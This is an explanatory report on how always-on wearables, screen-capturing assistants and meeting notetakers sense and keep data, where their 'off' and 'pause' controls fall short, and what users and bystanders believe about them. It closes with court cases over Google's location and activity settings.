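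*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey paper, points out a similar limit in a two-week diary study of people who wore camera glasses. The study collected the wearers' accounts of bystanders but did not measure how many bystanders noticed the recording. There appears to be no count for glasses comparable to Portnoff and colleagues' figures for webcams.

The same survey describes a wearable recorder that captures sound only while the wearer speaks. When 150 people judged it from videos, it scored better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. It can still record a bystander who talks at the same time as the wearer.

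### What each control costs in convenience

The table shows what people have to do to stop each device from capturing speech and to use the assistant again. The voice-level, gaze and Candid Mic designs are laboratory prototypes, so their entries describe how they are meant to work.

| Control | To stop capture | To use the assistant again | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in mute button | Walk to the speaker and press | Walk back and press again | None while the microphone is on |
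| Remote-controlled socket | Press the remote | Press the remote and wait for the speaker to restart | The whole speaker stops working, including music |
| Obfuscator | Press the remote | Press the remote | Space beside the speaker, a cable and electricity |
| Privacy Hat | Put an object on the speaker | Remove the object | The speaker has to stand within reach and in view |
| Candid Mic | Close the case | Open the case | No hands-free use; needs light and extra radio equipment |
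| Voice level | Speak quietly | Speak up | A loud television or argument can turn the microphone on |
| Gaze | Look away | Face the speaker | A camera stays on; no use from another room |
| The Pen | Take it off | Put it on and press | Speaking aloud and wearing a camera in front of others |

What happens when someone forgets a step matters more than the number of steps. A person who forgets to use a mute button, the socket, Obfuscator or the Privacy Hat before a private conversation leaves the microphone on, and nothing alerts them. With the voice-level and gaze controls, a person who forgets to speak up or face the speaker gets no answer, notices at once and tries again. Candid Mic has both problems, because it doesn't work until someone opens the case, and its microphone keeps working if they forget to close it.

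## Watches, glasses and pendants that sense all day

People wear watches and glasses to the office, the café and the doctor's waiting room, where most people within range know nothing about the device's settings. A smart speaker stays in one room, and regular visitors can at least learn that it is there. Apple, Meta and Google released new wearables or safeguards for them in the second half of 2026. Apple has published the most detail about what its device does before anyone presses a button.

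### What an Apple Watch hears before the press

Apple announced the Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 on 9 September 2026 with a group of features called Audio Intelligence. Sound Recognition warns the wearer of sirens, alarms and doorbells, and Music Recognition names songs playing nearby. Live Rewind and Siri Recap, which turn conversation into text, became available in beta on 3 November and are off until the wearer turns them on. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, reports that Apple bars anyone under 18 from using the two features. They will not work in the EU at first.

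Live Rewind helps Apple Watch wearers who have just missed what someone said. When the wearer double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch, the screen shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. According to Apple's privacy paper, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, sound from the microphone enters a buffer where new audio continuously replaces old. The buffer is in the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the rest of the watch's software cannot reach. After the press, the watch sends the buffered audio to the wearer's iPhone, which transcribes it and sends back the text, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

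Apple states that Live Rewind "only activates when you deliberately double-press the Digital Crown". This is accurate about activation, but the watch then shows words spoken before the press. Android Authority points out that it can do this only if it already had access to that audio in some form. A watch with Live Rewind turned on is therefore in standby, with a rolling buffer much like an Echo's.

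An Echo uploads about half a second of audio from before the wake word, while Live Rewind is designed to recover the 15 seconds before the press, about 30 times as much. Fifteen seconds is about 33 words at the pace of the television dialogue that Dubois and colleagues played to smart speakers. The press may count as the wearer's consent, but a friend who would rather not have a transcript made has already spoken by the time the watch chimes.

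The wearer turns Siri Recap on once, rather than for each conversation, and can let it run all day, set it to run at certain times or places, or switch it on and off by hand. While it is running, a small AI model on the watch checks whether anyone nearby is speaking. If it detects a conversation, the audio goes into the Secure Exclave, and the watch encrypts it and sends it to a matching compartment in the iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech and cuts the transcript to less than half its length by removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone. Both devices delete the audio.

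The phone then sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks that need more power than a phone has. A model there writes a short summary, which appears in the Siri app. According to *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (Fortuna, 2026), the information sent with the text includes what was playing on the device, calendar entries, and rough locations such as "home" or "grocery store", but not exact coordinates.

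Amazon receives no audio when two people talk for two minutes beside an Echo on standby. They say about 260 words in that time, and if one of them is wearing a watch with Siri Recap running, a condensed version of up to 130 words can go to Apple's servers. Neither person has said a wake word or pressed anything while talking. The wearer activated the feature only by choosing settings, perhaps weeks earlier.

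### Apple's case, and the word "recording"

Apple emphasises that the features are opt-in and that nobody, including the wearer and Apple, can access the audio. It tells users that there is nothing to hand over if anyone asks, "because no recording exists". Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, considers the design well thought out. If it works as Apple describes, a thief or an investigator who searched the watch would find no audio file. People whose whole conversations were recorded and saved would not have that protection.

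Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* reports that Apple presented the features as an alternative to gadgets that record whole conversations. *Audio Intelligence* (mjtsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, quotes a similar argument from the Apple commentator John Gruber. He thinks personal devices that listen all day are inevitable and would rather see Apple set an example with a limited version. He also defends restricting Siri Recap to a watch, since nobody can leave the watch on a desk to summarise a meeting they are not attending.

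These arguments are convincing about audio, but much of what people said is kept as text. Apple writes that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", yet on the same page it describes how the phone transcribes each conversation before condensing it. The wearer never sees that transcript, only a summary. Summaries disappear after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves them, and they can also be exported to other apps.

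Apple also states in its watch app that the two features "do not create audio recordings". Joseph Cox tested both features for the news site 404 Media in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), he considered that line disingenuous because Apple describes the devices in other documents as recording audio and then deleting it. Apple can reasonably distinguish a buffer from a saved file, as Amazon does for the Echo, but a wearer could easily take Apple's statement to mean that nothing remains of the conversation. This misunderstanding seems likely, because many of the speaker users whom Cheng and Ramokapane interviewed did not know that companies kept their requests as text.

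The promise that nobody can read the text also depends on Apple's servers. Apple says it cannot access data in Private Cloud Compute, that the servers do not store it, and that outside experts can verify this. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) notes that the servers still have to decrypt the text to process it, which makes this less secure than processing everything on the wearer's own devices.

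### The people at the next table

When someone uses Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime, even if it is on silent or connected to headphones, and an animation fills its screen. Siri Recap gives people nearby no comparable signal, and the watch notifies only the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. Apple advises wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive", but the wearer decides when to use the feature.

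Cox wore a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, with Siri Recap set to listen all day. In a café, the watch summarised his chat with a barista, who did not know about it. While Cox sat in a corner typing, it also summarised what the barista said to other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details. At home, the watch produced summaries of a therapy session that Cox's partner was having and of some of the partner's phone conversation in a different room.

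Apple says Siri Recap favours conversations the wearer is taking part in, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. It also pauses while the wearer listens to something through headphones. When Cox asked about the other customers, Apple replied that the feature summarises the conversations most audible to the wearer, such as a lecture in a quiet room. A watch that can summarise a lecture has to accept speech from someone the wearer never answers, so it might not distinguish a barista in a quiet café from a lecturer.

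This was one reporter's test of beta software on its broadest setting, so it cannot show how often Siri Recap picks up strangers. The summaries also contained errors, and Cox's partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of testing, has a different complaint, that the privacy safeguards make the feature less useful. Both complaints may be right, since a summary can be too vague to help the wearer remember a meeting and still reveal something private about a stranger.

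Apple also says its summaries do not attribute speech to particular people, although they may include names spoken aloud. This gives some protection in a crowded room, but very little to Cox's partner, because there was no doubt about whose therapy session it was.

A chime would be a poor solution for Siri Recap. Someone who met the wearer at ten would not hear a chime that sounded when the session started at nine, and a chime before every conversation would soon drive the wearer to turn the feature off. In Cox's test, people in mid-conversation sometimes could not hear even Live Rewind's single chime. A light that stayed on would suit continuous listening better, if people noticed it and knew what it meant.

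The chime may mislead people about Siri Recap. One commenter on the mjtsai post wrote that every "tech person" they had spoken to defended the watch by saying that it gives an alert and only covers 15 seconds. These people had missed the feature that summarises conversations all day. This is only one commenter's account, but the mistake is easy to make, and someone who made it would assume a silent watch was not listening.

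### What the light on a pair of glasses covers

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but have microphones, speakers and, on most models, a camera. Wearers can call the assistant by saying "Hey Meta", so a microphone has to listen for the phrase, as on a smart speaker. The digital rights group EFF reports that Meta saves the audio of conversations with its assistant by default, and that wearers who don't want it kept have to delete each recording by hand.

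The light on the frame shows when the camera is recording, and the glasses will not start recording if something is covering it. Until August 2026, however, they checked whether it was covered only at the start, so a wearer could begin filming and then cover it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*). Some owners had also had the light removed. A bystander who looked for the light and didn't see it could therefore still have been on camera.

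Meta has since made an update mandatory. According to Kashif (2026), in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*, the glasses now check the light continuously, and they stop recording and disable the camera if anything blocks it. Damaging the light also disables the camera. This is a clear improvement, but the guarantee still depends on sensors and software detecting interference, not on a fixed circuit like the one behind the Echo's microphone button. Meta's head of wearables, Alex Himel, has acknowledged that more updates will probably be needed as people find new ways around the check.

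The new audio glasses that Kashif describes have no camera, which removes the worry about secret filming, but they still have a microphone for calls and the assistant. People who have learned to check glasses for a lens and a light may well conclude that this pair senses nothing.

Meta may also be planning glasses that sense all the time. In *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses*, Sarwar (2026) reported in July that the company was testing prototypes of "super sensing" glasses, which would gather information about the wearer's life and feed it to an AI agent. Meta may never sell them. A recording light on them would never go out, which is the flaw that Tabassum and colleagues saw in indicators for always-listening assistants.

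In November 2026, Google set out safeguards for glasses that run its Gemini assistant. The bystanders it consulted over several years said that a sign that the glasses were recording would help them most. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, and that sensors should block the capture if someone covers or tampers with the light.

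Gemini also uses the camera when the wearer asks about something in view. Google says the glasses will obscure bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image, and that it keeps these images out of the wearer's Gemini history, AI training and advertising. In July, eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) had criticized Google for not saying which uses of the camera turn on the light. The November description mentions only photos and videos for the gallery. If the light stays off for questions to Gemini, a bystander who sees no light may think the camera is off while Gemini is using it, although the wearer is not saving a photo.

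Pogorelec stresses that the tamper detection and face obscuring are design intentions, and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Otherwise, Google relies on its terms, which forbid wearers to record people without permission and allow Google to disable the glasses of anyone who breaks them.

Makers of pendants and other clip-on recorders also place the responsibility on the wearer. Fortuna reports that Plaud, which sells wearable note-takers, tells customers to get any consent the law requires, and that Amazon's Bee makes the wearer liable for data about children. Bee's subscribers opt in to its shopping suggestions, but someone else's remark may prompt one. The companies' terms may determine who is to blame afterwards, but people in the room don't learn from them that a microphone is on.

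The table shows what starts each kind of capture and what other people can notice, as the makers describe it.

| Product and feature | What starts the capture | What it captures | Signal to people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, Live Rewind | A double press | The 15 seconds of speech before the press | A chime and an animation on the watch |
| Apple Watch, Siri Recap | A schedule or switch the wearer set earlier | Conversations while it is running, kept as summaries | None |
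| Meta glasses, camera | The wearer takes a photo or video | Images, and sound with video | A light on the frame |
| Google glasses, gallery | The wearer takes a photo or video | Images, and sound with video | A light on the frame |
| Google glasses, question to Gemini | The wearer asks about something in view | An image with faces obscured | Unclear; Google describes the light only for the gallery |

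### What wearers themselves have reported

The best evidence about users' beliefs still comes from the surveys of speaker owners. Two 2026 studies of wearables address related questions, but neither covers what wearers think a device senses when they are not using it.

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an "always-on" assistant that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. During a session, it streams audio and about one image a second to Google's Gemini, and a software agent carries out requests such as adding a product to a shopping basket. In a laboratory test, 12 people completed tasks 13–37% faster with it than with simpler systems that lacked either the continuous view or the agent. Four of the researchers then used it in their daily lives in February and March 2026.

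The wearers used it for 25.8 hours over a combined 55 days, or just under half an hour a day. It was "always-on" only within a session, and the wearers decided when each session began. The median session lasted 16 minutes, which at one image a second is about 960 images. Only 39% of the requests used the camera, and an audio-only mode was available.

One of the four decided after a casual conversation that it was worth saving and said "save this conversation to memory". The system could save it because it had been capturing audio all along. Another asked about a printed paper after it had moved out of view, and the system answered from earlier images. As with Live Rewind, both made their requests after the capture, but this system could reach back much further than 15 seconds.

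Liu and colleagues report that the wearers worried less about privacy than they had expected, because "all data remains under user control". That claim is hard to reconcile with a live stream to Google. The wearers had also designed the system, so they understood it far better than a customer would. Without a screen, even they had difficulty telling whether a task was still running or had failed.

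Liu and colleagues were more concerned about bystanders. Someone near a camera may worry about being recorded, but these glasses could also identify a person and search for information about them. They think this may feel different enough from being recorded to need its own study, and they kept the daily-life trial within the team partly because of the privacy risks.

For *Living Inside the Black Box*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people whom the Chinese authorities had required to wear electronic monitors, mostly GPS ankle devices. Participants knew the device was always on but didn't know how officials would interpret its data. One said, "When someone watches me, I know what they see", and found it more distressing to be judged from data.

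Almost all of them ran small experiments to find out. One man stood still at the edge of his permitted zone and watched whether the dot on his phone drifted outside. A woman charged her device and waited all day for the battery to run out. Twenty of the 24 described staying well within the rules when they remained unsure, for example by taking a detour to avoid a permitted street near the boundary. Nearly three months after her device came off, one woman was still working out where she could go and when she had to be back.

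Meng and colleagues warn against applying these findings directly to other settings. They expect the findings to be most relevant where people can hardly refuse the sensing and someone else draws serious conclusions from it. A person who buys a watch and can take it off is in a very different position. An employee whose manager wears one to every meeting may be more like Meng's participants, although the employee is a bystander, not the wearer.

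The experiments also depended on feedback. The man at the boundary could watch a dot, and Siri Recap users can read its summaries, which is how Cox discovered that his watch had picked up the other customers. Those customers had no such feedback. Wearers may therefore correct some of their mistaken beliefs through use, while bystanders keep theirs.

### Which findings about speakers should carry over

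Until researchers ask wearers directly, any account of their beliefs has to rely on research about smart speakers, some of which applies better than the rest. The confusion between sensing, recording and sending will probably carry over, because it isn't specific to speakers and Apple's wording encourages it. A wearer can correctly believe that the watch keeps no audio and still be surprised to find a summary of last night's argument in the Siri app.

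Wearers will probably also forget to turn sensing off, since people in Mhaidli and colleagues' experiment often failed to press mute. Siri Recap's schedule helps because a wearer can permanently exclude their home. But a schedule works only for private conversations that happen at predictable times and places. A colleague may share bad news at work, during hours when many wearers would want the feature on.

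Siri Recap does not keep the audio, and an hour of constant talk, condensed to half its length, comes to less than 25 kilobytes of text. A common reason for trusting smart speakers is that storing so much audio would be impractical, and anyone who applies that reasoning to a watch will underestimate what it can retain.

Wearers also have no good equivalent to unplugging a speaker, the last resort for speaker owners. They can take the device off, but a watch may also be tracking its owner's heart rate or alerting a deaf wearer to a fire alarm, and people with prescription lenses in their smart glasses need them to see. Keeping the device in another room, as some Saudi speaker owners did, defeats the purpose of a wearable. Wearers will therefore depend more on software settings, which speaker owners often distrusted.

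Misactivation rates from tests of smart speakers should not be applied to wearables. The speakers stayed still, whereas a watch moves under sleeves and through traffic noise. Siri Recap also has no wake word to mishear. Its typical error is to summarise a conversation the wearer is not part of. Cox's test shows that this happens, but measuring how often would require many wearers and a record of who was talking to whom.

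Findings about indicators apply only partly to wearables. In the webcam experiment by Portnoff and colleagues, most people missed a light beside the screen they were using. Someone talking to a person in smart glasses may be more likely to notice a light because they are looking at the wearer's face, while a passer-by will probably be less likely to notice it. Siri Recap gives no signal, so these findings do not apply to it.

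The largest difference between speakers and wearables is who holds the mistaken belief. Researchers mostly studied speaker owners, who chose the device and can open its settings, but far more of the people within range of a wearable are strangers. They may wrongly assume that it is listening or that it isn't. The barista assumed that a customer's watch was not listening, and was wrong. Another reader of the mjtsai post planned to be wary of anyone wearing one of the new watches, because they could not see whether it was transcribing. That reader will often be wrong too, since the features are off by default and work only on the Series 12 and Ultra 4. Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, most of which cannot run Siri Recap, and few strangers could tell which ones can.

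## Assistants that watch screens and meetings

A computer screen shows its owner's email, bank balance and half-written letters, so an assistant that captures it can learn a lot without a microphone or camera. Some assistants take screenshots every few seconds. The best-known example is Recall, a Windows 11 feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Other assistants read the web pages a person opens or build up a memory of their work. Meeting tools join online calls and transcribe them.

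### How Recall works

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. It does nothing until the user opts in. After that, it saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and whenever the content of the active window changes, according to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*. In instructions written before the release, Microsoft said Recall would save a snapshot every five seconds if the screen had changed. At that rate, an hour of steady work could produce up to 720 snapshots. Recall does not record sound or continuous video.

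Software on the computer then reads the text in each snapshot and converts text and images into lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers. This lets users search in ordinary words. In Microsoft's example, someone who types "goat cheese pizza" finds the recipe they saw that morning, and may also get similar results, such as lasagna.

Recall leaves out private browsing windows in supported browsers and any apps and websites the user lists. Another filter, on by default, is meant to skip snapshots that show passwords, card numbers or national ID numbers. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that a post from a filtered website can still appear in a snapshot if a news article embeds it, and that the site's name can appear in a list of tabs or in the browser history. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security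 Disaster* describes a 2025 test in which the sensitive-information filter caught some banking details and missed others. The filters reduce what Recall keeps, but a bank the user has listed may still appear.

Recall's snapshots stay on the computer in encrypted form. The user needs a face or fingerprint scan to set up Recall and to look through the snapshots, though a PIN can serve as a fallback for viewing them after setup. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, neither the company nor other people with accounts on the same computer can see the snapshots. Employers cannot see them either, or start them on an employee's behalf, but they can block the feature. In the European Economic Area, users can export their snapshots to other apps. One export option keeps running until the user turns it off or resets Recall, with a reminder every 30 days.

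### What "pause", "off" and "remove" do

In the pre-release version of Recall, users paused snapshots by clicking an icon in the corner of the screen and choosing "Pause until tomorrow". A slash appeared through the icon, and snapshots restarted automatically at midnight. Richard's more recent guide, *How to Pause or Resume Recall Snapshots in Windows 11*, describes the same midnight restart. Someone who pauses Recall at 11.30 pm to do their accounts therefore has only half an hour without snapshots.

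Turning off "Save snapshots" in the Recall settings stops new snapshots from being saved until the user turns it on again, but it doesn't delete existing ones. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* lists deletion as a separate step, in which users can delete snapshots from the past hour, day, week or month, or all of them. Users can also limit how long snapshots are kept, from 30 to 180 days. Without a limit, old snapshots stay until they fill the space reserved for them, which by default is 25 GB on computers with the least storage and 150 GB on those with the most. When saving is off, the "Now" button in Recall still takes a snapshot, but Recall does not keep it.

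Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for administrators, describes a policy employers can set called "Turn off saving snapshots for Recall". Unlike the similarly named switch at home, this policy also deletes the snapshots already on the computer. An employee who has seen this at work could easily expect the home switch to do the same.

Removing Recall takes the feature off the computer. When an administrator removes it by policy, Windows also deletes the saved snapshots, and the computer has to restart. Anyone removing it at home can delete the snapshots first to be certain they are gone.

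### The objections of 2024 and the redesign

Microsoft had planned to release Recall on 18 June 2024. Critics objected that it would keep a searchable record of nearly everything a person did and store it unencrypted. Any program on the computer, including malware, could have read the files. AleksandarK reported in *Microsoft Delays Controversial "Recall" Feature for Windows 11 24H2* that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called Recall a "security nightmare". Microsoft withdrew Recall from the June release and moved it to its testing programme.

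Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out the new design that September. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and users could remove it. Windows would encrypt every snapshot and decrypt it only inside a protected area of memory, after the user had confirmed their identity. One stated principle was that users should be "present and intentional" when they use Recall. Users must confirm their identity to open Recall, search it or change its settings, but not for each snapshot, because Recall takes those in the background, perhaps months after the user agreed to them.

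Owners of Copilot+ PCs received this version in April 2025. The same month, the University of Pennsylvania's security office urged its administrators to disable it. A year later, the Swiss security specialist Alexander Hagenah published a tool that copies snapshots after they leave the protected area, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). The tool doesn't break the encryption, but once the owner has unlocked Recall, a malicious program running under their ordinary account can copy what Recall displays. Microsoft replied that this did not bypass its security, because Recall was working as intended.

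Malware on an unlocked computer can do a lot of damage with or without Recall, but Recall adds an archive of months of screen activity that most people would not otherwise have. If the owner turns off saving without deleting the old snapshots, malware can still copy them.

According to GeekWire, under 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026. That January, Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11* had reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and that the company was looking for ways to develop the idea.

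In October 2026, news came out that Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, or Project Pantheon, which saves only what the user adds by hand. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, stresses that Microsoft has not confirmed a release or any link with Recall. Having to add each item removes most of the doubt about when capture happens, but the app loses what makes Recall useful, because people have to know in advance what they will want to find.

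### Background memory in OpenAI's tools

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature that works much more like Recall. As of May 2026, the feature's documentation, *Chronicle*, describes it as an opt-in preview for Mac users with OpenAI's Pro subscription. It was not available in Europe at first, but OpenAI later extended it there, according to *Now in Europe*, an announcement on its forum. The Codex app has since become part of the ChatGPT desktop app.

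Chronicle captures the screen in the background so that users do not have to explain what they have been working on. It saves the captures in a temporary folder. At intervals, it starts a short Codex session that may receive some of the screenshots, the text in them, their times and file locations. OpenAI's servers process this material into written summaries, called memories, which the Mac stores as ordinary text files. Chronicle has no access to the microphone.

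OpenAI says it does not keep the screenshots on its servers after processing, unless the law requires it, and does not train its models on them. When Codex uses a memory in a later conversation, however, OpenAI may train its models on the memory's contents if the user's settings allow it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* contrasts Chronicle's unencrypted memories with Recall's encrypted store. Chronicle's lack of encryption in May 2026 was a weakness that had helped delay Recall two years earlier, and OpenAI warns that other programs on the computer can read the files. Recall keeps far more images for far longer, but sends none of them to Microsoft. Which is riskier depends on whether a person worries more about someone getting into their computer or about a company receiving images of their screen.

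OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, reads pages instead of photographing the screen. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, if users opt in to "browser memories", OpenAI summarises the pages they visit on its servers. It deletes the page contents immediately after summarising them and the summaries within seven days, but it keeps what it learned from them as memories, such as that someone is planning a trip to Big Sur. Filters are meant to keep out bank details and medical records. Users can hide a page from ChatGPT, and those with a recent version of macOS can have the summaries made on their own computer.

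### What continues after the user stops

The table covers someone who has opted in to all three features.

| What the user does | Recall | Chronicle | Atlas browser memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the assistant's window or chat | Snapshots continue, because a background service takes them | OpenAI's documentation does not specify; the stated ways to stop are to pause or disable it | Memories come from browsing, so ending a chat does not switch them off |
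| Pauses | No new snapshots until midnight; old ones stay | No new memories from the screen until the user resumes; old ones stay | No pause button, but the user can browse in an incognito window |
| Switches the feature off | No new snapshots; old ones stay until deletion or the age limit | No new memories from the screen; deleting old ones means deleting their files | No new browser memories; diagnostic logs, on by default, have their own switch |

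Users can just as easily misread what deletion removes. Deleting every chat in Atlas leaves the browser memories in place, but deleting the browsing history also removes the memories that came from it. Chronicle deletes screen captures more than six hours old, but OpenAI promises this only "while Chronicle is running", so it is unclear what happens to the last few hours of captures when someone switches it off.

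Codex also makes memories from conversations. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, to avoid summarising unfinished work. Codex therefore starts processing a conversation after the user has finished with it. One setting controls whether Codex makes new memories, and another controls whether it uses existing ones. Someone who turns off only the second will stop seeing signs that Codex remembers anything, but Codex will keep adding to its memory files.

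A Chronicle user could wrongly assume that nothing is left once the screenshots are deleted, much as speaker users did not know that companies kept their requests as text. The opposite mistake is just as likely. Someone who has heard that Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds may believe that Microsoft or their employer is looking at them, which is wrong if Microsoft describes the design correctly. The same belief about Chronicle would be partly right, because some screenshots do go to OpenAI.

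### Consent from the host and from everyone else

A screen also shows what other people have sent. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* points out that Recall will keep a photo meant to disappear after one viewing if just one person in the conversation uses it. Each person with an account on a shared computer has to opt in separately, but the sender of the photo gets no such choice. The icon that shows when Recall is saving appears only on the user's screen.

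OpenAI tells customers to pause Chronicle before meetings and not to use it to record meetings or communications with others without their consent. As with the pendants and clip-on recorders, this makes the user responsible for protecting everyone else's privacy. A user who forgets to pause it before a video call could capture the faces, shared documents and written chat of people who have never heard of Chronicle.

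AI meeting notetakers record conversations. Otter's notetaker, for example, can join a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams call as an extra participant and transcribe what everyone says. Once the host has linked a calendar, it can join scheduled meetings without being asked each time. The host therefore consents when they link the calendar, but the other participants have no equivalent moment of consent. They may notice an unfamiliar name in the participant list and ask about it, or they may join late and never check the list.

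*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, concerns this difference. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleged that the notetaker had recorded, without his consent, a Zoom call he took part in. The complaint also alleged that Otter left it to account holders to get everyone else's permission and used the recordings to train its own software. A host's agreement could still matter legally in places where one person's consent is enough to record a call, but it does not show what the other participants knew.

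Muting works better against a notetaker that joins the call as a participant than it does in a room with a smart speaker. The notetaker receives the same audio as the other participants, so a guest who mutes keeps their words out of the transcript but cannot take part in the conversation. Some notetakers instead record the sound from the host's computer, so no extra name appears in the participant list.

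A guest who does notice can ask the host to remove the notetaker. That may be easy among colleagues of equal rank, but a job applicant may prefer to say nothing. The domestic workers interviewed by He and colleagues similarly had little room to object to their employers' cameras. If the host removes the notetaker ten minutes into the call, the transcript of those ten minutes will normally still be in the host's account.

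## Court cases over settings labelled "off"

The lawsuits that deal most closely with the meaning of "off" concern location and app data, which phones also collect in the background, rather than sound or screenshots. In the two largest, people turned off a Google setting, but Google still collected some data. The parties disputed what the setting had led people to believe.

### Google's Location History

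Location History is a Google account setting that maps everywhere a person has been, using signals from their phone. It is off by default. For years, Google told users on a help page, "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." The Associated Press reported in August 2018 that Google kept storing locations when the setting was off, and the Arizona Attorney General's *Notice of Lodging Unredacted Complaint and Exhibits* (2020) called Google's statement "blatantly false".

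Google also saved locations through a second setting, Web & App Activity, which was on by default. The Iowa Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, Iowa's copy of a 2022 agreement between Google and 40 states, says the setting recorded where people were when they used products such as Search or Maps. It did this even if they had turned off Location History. For example, if someone asked Google Assistant who wrote a book, Google saved the time and their location.

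Users had little chance of finding out that Web & App Activity covered location. Until 2018, Google did not mention the setting when people set up an account. It then added a way to disable it, but new users had to open "More options" and follow another link to learn that it covered location. The page for reviewing stored activity presented Location History as the only location setting.

The states found that even with both settings off, Google still collected location when people used products such as its app store. It also stored the locations of people who had signed out, under an identifier used in place of their account.

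Turning off Location History did stop some tracking. According to the states, that setting followed people's movements continuously, while Web & App Activity recorded their location when they used certain products. With only Location History off, a less complete record remained.

Google agreed to pay the 40 states $391.5 million. According to Time, Google responded that the investigation concerned outdated policies. Under the agreement, Google does not admit the states' findings or any breach of the law. But in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches historic settlement with Google over location-tracking practices* (2022), Keith Ellison, who joined the agreement for Minnesota, announced that Google had "lied to consumers".

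Some of the agreement's terms changed what Google does with data. Google must delete, within 30 days, locations that Web & App Activity takes from a device or an IP address, and it needs a user's express consent before it shares a precise location with an advertiser. Many of the other terms concern what Google must explain to users. For example, the states had found that Google still used location to target adverts when users had switched off personalised adverts, and they called the setting an "illusion of control". Google may continue to do this but must tell users that the switch does not prevent it.

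Other cases over the same settings also settled. Arizona, which had sued on its own, received $85 million, according to Axios' *Google will pay states $392 million in settlement over privacy* (2022). California received $93 million, as Courthouse News reported. In a private class action, Google agreed to pay $62 million to the lawyers and outside organisations, and nothing to users. A divided appeals court upheld that arrangement because paying everyone directly was "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

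### Rodriguez v. Google

The second case went to a jury, which is rare in consumer privacy. Anibal Rodriguez and others sued Google in July 2020 on behalf of people who had switched off Web & App Activity or an option beneath it. That option covered "Chrome history and activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". The plaintiffs thought switching it off would stop Google from collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps.

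Google did not deny that it still collected some data when the setting was off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) explains how. Many developers build a free Google tool, Analytics for Firebase, into their apps, and an expert for the plaintiffs estimated that 60% of the top apps use it. The tool automatically sends Google device identifiers and a record of how users interact with adverts, whatever their settings. If a person sees an advert and later buys something in the app, Google can connect the two events and show the advertiser that the advert worked.

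The switch did have an effect. Google said its software checked the setting and, if it was off, stored the data under a device identifier, separate from the person's Google account. Company policy also forbade staff from combining the two sets of records. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Google checked the setting only after collecting the data. Before the trial, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that the plaintiffs had shown Google could technically combine the records into detailed profiles of these users, but had no evidence that it did. So people who thought "off" stopped the collection were mistaken, while the belief that Google kept profiling them by name was unproven.

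Google's defence relied on the wording of the settings page, where users could choose which settings "will save data in your Google Account". The app data was not saved in anyone's account. Google argued that users who read this wording alongside its privacy policy would have understood that the switch did not cover anonymous record-keeping, and had therefore consented to it. Google also argued that the record-keeping harmed nobody.

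The evidence about users' beliefs came partly from Google itself. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), the jury saw a Google-commissioned survey in which participants expected the switch to stop their activity from being saved. It also saw an email in which an employee wrote that the wording gave people a "false sense of security" and called it "very deceptive". Google had argued before the trial that such remarks were mostly suggestions for improvement, some of them from staff who did not know the setting well. The survey is harder to dismiss than the email, because Google had asked users directly and their answers contradicted its own interpretation of the switch.

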